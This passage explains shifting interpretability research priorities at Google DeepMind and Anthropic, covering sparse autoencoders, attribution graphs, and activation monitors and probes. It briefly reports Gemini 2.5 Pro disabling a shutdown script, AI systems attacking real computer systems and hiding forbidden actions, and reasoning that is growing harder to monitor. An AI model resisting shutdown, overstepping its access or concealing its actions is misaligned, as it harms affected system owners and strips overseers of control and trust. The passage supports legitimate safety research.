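The team thinks it would have learned more in 2024 by testing autoencoders on practical tasks than by trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Nobody knew what a somewhat lower reconstruction error would allow researchers to do. The team now recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. For example, the researchers needed no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals to find out why it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

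Sparse autoencoders keep a smaller role in this programme. The team still calls them a powerful tool for discovery and supports research on using them in audits, but it prefers a purpose-built dataset when the concept is known. It also considers attribution graphs a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. Three weeks after the announcement, it released more autoencoders for others to use in *Gemma Scope 2*.

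Other researchers objected to the change. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that their discoverers could not have explained in advance how they would be useful. Leo Gao, who had led the work on TopK autoencoders and weight-sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still worth pursuing because researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should continue this work, but thinks too many are already doing it.

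Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models into interpretable components and explain how these work together, which is the aim behind both sparse autoencoders and circuits. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

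One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations. It also needs to explain incidents, since Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

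Anthropic was still developing sparse methods in the months before this announcement. In June 2026 it published preliminary work on autoencoders trained on averages over whole turns of a conversation, and its researchers used attribution graphs to check the natural language autoencoder's account of the rigged calculator. Latents may be less useful for monitoring. A monitor has to run on a very large number of tokens, which rules out generating a written description of every activation. Latents require little enough computation to be practical, but when the unwanted behaviour is known in advance, ordinary probes require even less and have usually been more accurate.
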